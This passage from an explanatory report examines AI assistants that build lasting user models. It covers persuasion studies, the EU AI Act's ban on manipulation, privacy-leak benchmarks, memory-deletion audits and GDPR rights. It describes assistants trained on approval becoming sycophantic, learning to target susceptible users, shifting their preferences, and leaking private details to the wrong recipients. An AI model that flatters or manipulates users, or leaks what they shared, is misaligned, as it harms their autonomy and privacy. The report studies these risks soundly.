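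The personal information probably helped less because people revealed their views during the conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns, so even a model without that information could adapt to what someone wrote.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so persuasion isn't always clearly distinct from manipulation.

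Some of the disagreement may come from studies measuring different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive people find a message from how much their attitudes change, because one can change without the other. Existing reviews can't resolve the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

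*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Assistants often misinterpret what users want, so a persuader relying on an assistant's inferences could lose some of the advantage of personalisation.

### What a lasting user model adds

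Salvi's and Hackenburg's teams used facts and opinions collected for their experiments, and Matz's used psychological profiles. None tested a user model built from earlier conversations. Such a model could reveal when someone is lonely, whom they trust and which arguments have persuaded them before. It could therefore make an assistant much more persuasive than demographic facts do, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

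The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues included a chatbot with memory, but it tested advice and reliance rather than deliberate persuasion. After the last conversation, participants decided which of the AI's suggestions for using a household object were plausible. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. They accepted slightly more plausible ones, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster over the five days. Both differences came from exploratory tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance.

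After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow advice than those in the control group. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot had no earlier session to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions to personalise may be responsible.

In the worst case, an assistant would build a model of a user over months and learn to use it against them. The evidence covers only some of these steps.

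| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on approval makes a deployed assistant more sycophantic | Real case, though OpenAI couldn't separate the effect of ratings from its other changes |
| The assistant learns to target susceptible users | Shown with simulated users |
| A lasting user model gives it the clues it needs | Inferred |
| Changing a user's preferences can score higher than serving them | Proved under stated assumptions |
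| An assistant learns to do this over months of use | Inferred |
| Personal information makes a model more persuasive | Shown with real people, but the effect was small in the largest study and absent in some others |
| Months of memory make it much more persuasive | Inferred |

### What EU law prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

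A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. The clause doesn't list gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, so it wouldn't automatically protect the users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to target, though the ban on deceptive techniques might.

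Both clauses cover systems that distort behaviour, even if that wasn't their objective. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it only wanted better ratings. But because of the word "purposefully", it's arguable whether the ban covers a model that learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it.

Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes many smaller cases. An assistant probably doesn't break the rule by flattering a user into sending a weak report or by moving her opinion on a tax by half a point. Encouraging a dependent user to start taking drugs again comes much closer to what the rule prohibits.

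## Privacy and control of stored user models

A stored user model can harm someone even if nobody uses it to manipulate her. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a user with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to recommend a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much might conclude that the user is no longer allergic.

The transcript of that conversation is accurate, but the user model now contains a false claim about her health that she never made. The assistant may rely on that claim months later when she asks where to have dinner.

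Correct inferences can cause harm too. A user who asks for recipes without soft cheese, and a week later about maternity leave, hasn't told the assistant that she is pregnant, but it can easily infer this. If the system stores that inference, it could later mention the pregnancy in an email to her manager, whom she hasn't told.

### What ordinary text gives away

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models guess personal details, such as location, income and sex, from the comments of real Reddit users. In the paper's example, someone complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of the details right on its first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people. The right answers came from human readers, so the test covered only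 details that a person could also have worked out, and it mainly shows that profiling strangers has become much cheaper.

An assistant usually has much more information about a user than a few public comments. Jain and colleagues found that just two weeks of coursework and everyday questions were often enough for GPT 4.1 Mini to describe students' politics with some accuracy.

Facts that seem harmless separately can identify someone when a system stores them together. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives the example of a user who is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. Garimella thinks two LinkedIn searches would probably find this person. A language model judged the risk of re-identification to be medium for 83% of 577 real users with at least three stored memories, and high for 13 people. These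 judgements don't show how many of the users an investigator could find. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that arise across sessions.

### What real users' memories contained

The most direct evidence of what ChatGPT stores comes from users who requested their own data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data donated by 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who obtained it using their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Garimella analysed a larger and more international set of donated data in a blog post presented as a first pass.

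| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| People with stored memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of about 1,200 |
| Entries | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Entries with no sign that the user asked for them | 96% | 99.4% |
| Health, religion and other specially protected data | 7% | – |
| Passwords, medical records, acute crises and similar | – | 0.7% |
| Details that identify other people | – | 5.8% |

Dash and colleagues looked for requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". This misses requests phrased differently, so the true share of unprompted entries may be slightly below 96%. But both audits found that ChatGPT writes nearly all of these notes without being asked.

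The shares reported as sensitive differ because Dash and colleagues counted any mention of health, while Garimella's category is much narrower. At the time of the first audit, OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asked, yet 54% of users with memories had at least one specially protected entry, and 35% had one about their health. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels and matched human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

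Garimella estimates that about 65% of memory entries reveal nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Rare exceptions include a student's database password and a list of psychiatric drugs with their doses. Dash and colleagues report that 52% of entries contain psychological information, but their definition includes any preference or goal. It covers a wish to improve at something as well as a fear of failure in career decisions.

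They also had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's earlier messages and memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is plausible, but the user may have been making a playlist for somebody else. Some entries rated as unsupported probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

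If about 9% of entries have little or no support, a user with 30 entries would have two or three such entries. Comparing entries with messages can't catch errors caused by jokes or by requests made for someone else. Both audits cover only separate saved entries, so they leave out whatever ChatGPT infers in the background from past chats.

### When a remembered fact reaches the wrong person

Suppose a nurse whose licence has been suspended asks an assistant to help her reply to the licensing board. She has to discuss the suspension with the board, and probably with her lawyer. Later she asks the assistant to negotiate a lease, and it mentions the suspension in a message to the landlord. The information is true, and she gave it to the assistant willingly, but most people would still consider this a breach of her privacy.

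In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and a privacy breach occurs when it flows somewhere those norms don't allow. Whether a fact is private therefore depends on the setting, so a memory system can't protect privacy just by marking certain facts as secret.

The nurse is invented, but the message to the landlord is a real result from *CIMemories*, a benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025). Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether irrelevant memories get into answers to the user. In *CIMemories*, the message is for someone else, and the user can't take it back once it is sent.

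1. A language model invents ten people, each with about 147 personal details.
2. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan, and each task requires a message to a particular recipient.
3. GPT-5 judges which details each message needs and which it should leave out. It does this while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the benchmark counts only the cases where all three agree.
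4. The model under test receives all the memories and writes each message five times. Another model checks which details it revealed.

The violation score is the share of details that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that it includes.

| Model | Violations (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
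| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

These scores count a detail as leaked if it appears in at least one unsuitable message. This seems right for privacy, because a landlord who has learned of the suspension once won't forget it, but it means that the scores rise with the number of messages. If a detail has a probability p of leaking in each unsuitable message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance per message becomes 63% after 100 messages. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it wrote every message five times. The last figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 leaks a quarter of a person's details in every message.

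GPT-4o leaked the least information of these models, but it also omitted the most information that the messages needed. Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy also reduced violations but made its messages less complete. Models often choose the right subject and then include too much about it. For example, when writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial details it needed but also leaked 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with little loss of completeness in the one pair of models that Mireshghallah and colleagues compared.

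The test may exaggerate the danger in some respects. Its prompt includes every memory and an instruction to consider them when writing, whereas many products retrieve only a few. GPT-5 also wrote the labels that determined its own score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

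Training can help where instructions don't. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept the violation rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. The larger Qwen model in the original test had a rate of 69%, so scores from different papers probably aren't comparable. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model worse at selecting what to share. For example, a model trained to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who has tested a model for such leaks therefore needs to repeat the test after further training.

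*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports a proof of concept with Gemini, a deployed product. Gemini sent emails for an invented user, and 59 of 83 personal details, including her immigration status and a miscarriage, reached an outside recipient at least once. The test's threat model includes text written by an attacker, so the result shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary emails.

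### What each control leaves untouched

Assistants let users inspect and change stored data, but each control covers only part of it. The table shows the main controls in ChatGPT, mostly as OpenAI described them in October 2026.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory summary | Shows the main points of what ChatGPT remembers | Details that the summary omits |
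| Correcting the summary or a memory | Changes what ChatGPT uses in future | The original chat and any messages already sent |
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to something less | The information and its source |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | A separate memory saved from it |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
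| Turning memory off | Stops personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories | Existing memories, which ChatGPT can still use unless the user chooses otherwise at the start |
| Disconnecting an app | Prevents future access | Past chats that used the app's content |
| Opting out of training | Keeps later chats out of training | Models already trained on earlier ones |

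To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. ChatGPT could learn the fact again from any copy that remains.

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested how well deletion works in five assistants. They created accounts for two invented people and mentioned their personal details in ordinary requests, without asking the assistant to remember anything. They chose unusual details that an assistant couldn't easily guess. The researchers then deleted the chats and asked about each detail, and later deleted the memories too and asked again.

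| Assistant | Details the user can see in memory (%) | Details that direct questions reveal (%) | Questions answered correctly, chats deleted (%) | Chats and memories deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 71.1 | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Copilot | 0 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

The first two columns of figures count details that appeared at least once, and the last two cover all the direct questions. Direct questions revealed far more details than ChatGPT showed the user, and deleting its memories reduced its correct answers by only about a quarter. Deletion made almost no difference for Copilot. Claude showed the user as many details as direct questions could reveal, and it answered almost none of the questions after deletion, so an assistant's memory can be both visible and easy to clear. Replika, a companion chatbot,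 still answered 13.4% of the questions correctly after deletion.

Some of ChatGPT's remaining answers may have a less worrying explanation. OpenAI says deletions can take time, and that it removes information remembered from past chats within 30 days after a user turns that feature off. The researchers also used the button that deletes saved memories, which may not clear the newer background summary. But a user who presses a button labelled "delete all" would reasonably expect it to delete everything. The study had only two invented users, and free accounts may behave differently from paid ones, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between the products.

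A software executive quoted in Kumari's *AI memory explained* points out that users usually can't see the numerical representations, training signals and logs derived from their data, or verify that a deletion has removed all of them. Outsiders can also corrupt stored memories, so a strange entry isn't necessarily the assistant's mistake.

Keeping the user model on the user's device avoids some of these problems because no company has to hold a copy. Kumari reports that Apple processes requests on the device when possible and sends those that need larger models to its servers, which Apple says don't keep the data afterwards. But local storage doesn't make the user model more accurate or stop the assistant from putting a fact in the wrong email.

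Another approach is to change what the assistant receives. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions so that they reveal less about the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their tests, more than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided linking the sensitive information to the user. The operator still sees the subject, however, and can easily infer that it concerns a user who asks about it every week. The assistant also loses information that might have improved its advice.

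### Whether people use the controls

Dash and colleagues studied regular ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations each and found only 25 who had ever explicitly asked it to change its memory. The search could have missed some requests, and it didn't count people who only read the list of memories in the settings. Still, most people in the group seem to have let ChatGPT manage its memory on its own.

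*Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 users about how they think an assistant's memory works. *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users about memory and privacy. Interviews with so few people can reveal kinds of misunderstanding, but not how common each one is. Surveying people about what they think remains after they delete a chat, and comparing their answers with the table above, would be more informative.

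Wrong inferences are probably the hardest errors for users to correct. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, while a wrong assumption can affect every answer without their noticing. A person with a gluten allergy has no reason to check whether the assistant still has it on record.

### What data protection law gives the user

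The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. An inferred note such as "prefers short emails", attached to somebody's account, is therefore personal data just as much as her address is. The law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including her preferences and interests, which is a fair description of building a user model. The main rights apply to such a model as follows:

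- **Access** (Article 15) lets the user obtain a copy of her personal data. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right.
- **Rectification** (Article 16) lets her have inaccurate data corrected. As Loomba and Leong note, Article 5 also requires the company to keep data accurate and up to date.
- **Erasure** (Article 17) lets her have data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when she withdraws the consent on which the company relied.
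- **Portability** (Article 20) lets her receive the data she provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company.
- **Objection** (Article 21) lets her object to some profiling, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on her.

Article 22 will rarely apply to an assistant that chooses the length of an email. It could apply if a lender used the same user model to reject a loan application automatically.

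Data about health, religion and similar matters has extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. A company generally needs a specific exception to process it, such as the person's explicit consent. It is hard to see how a user could explicitly consent to the system storing an inference she doesn't know it has made.

California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences. According to Loomba and Leong, it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information and gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate data.

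How easily a company can comply depends on where it keeps the user model. Loomba and Leong argue that an assistant's stored memories resemble a conventional database, whose entries a company can search, correct and delete. Data that has influenced a model's weights is much harder to remove. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which says that rectification or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it. That difficulty does not excuse a company from deleting text from a user's memory file.

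Jarin and colleagues want regulators to state explicitly that existing access and deletion rights cover assistant memory. They propose that companies disclose everything about a user that can influence the assistant's later behaviour, and that information count as deleted only if the assistant can no longer retrieve or use it. This standard would be useful because an outsider could test compliance by asking the assistant questions, as they did, without access to the company's systems.

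People whom users mention have less control over stored data than the users do. Garimella found identifying details about other people in the memories of 205 users, including children's names and ages and coworkers' opinions, and argues that the GDPR doesn't suit such data well. The GDPR gives rights to anyone the data describe, so a coworker could in principle ask OpenAI what it holds about her. But she would have to suspect that somebody had mentioned her, and the company would have to find her in someone else's account without revealing that user's private conversations.

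### Taking a user model to another assistant

An assistant's memory saves a user from repeating herself, but it also gives her a reason to stay with the same company, since the more the assistant knows about her, the more she would have to explain again elsewhere. Gaertner traces how companies came to advertise this kind of memory, from OpenAI's promise in 2024 to save people "from having to repeat information" to Altman's 2025 vision of systems that "get to know you over your life".

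The right to portability covers only data that a user "provided". Her conversations and written instructions fit that description much better than the conclusions a company drew from them. She can therefore take her conversations and instructions to a new assistant, but she may have no right to transfer the finished user model, in which case the new assistant would have to draw its own conclusions.

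The form in which a user model is stored affects how easily the user can switch assistants as much as the law does. Written preference descriptions, such as "short emails, no formal closing", make switching easier because another assistant can read them. An adapter or learned vector made for one language model generally won't work with a different one, even if the company provides the file.

Users whose assistant has learned only simple preferences may lose little by starting again, since the simulated users in Mehri and colleagues' experiment benefited from memory within a few sessions. Someone who has discussed her health, family and work with an assistant for three years would lose far more.

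Google's import tool makes switching assistants easier, but the summary it transfers may leave out anything the old assistant doesn't show its user. Importing the summary also doesn't delete anything from the old company's servers, so a user who switches has two user models to keep track of. If she imports her full chat history too, she gives a second company much more information about her private life.
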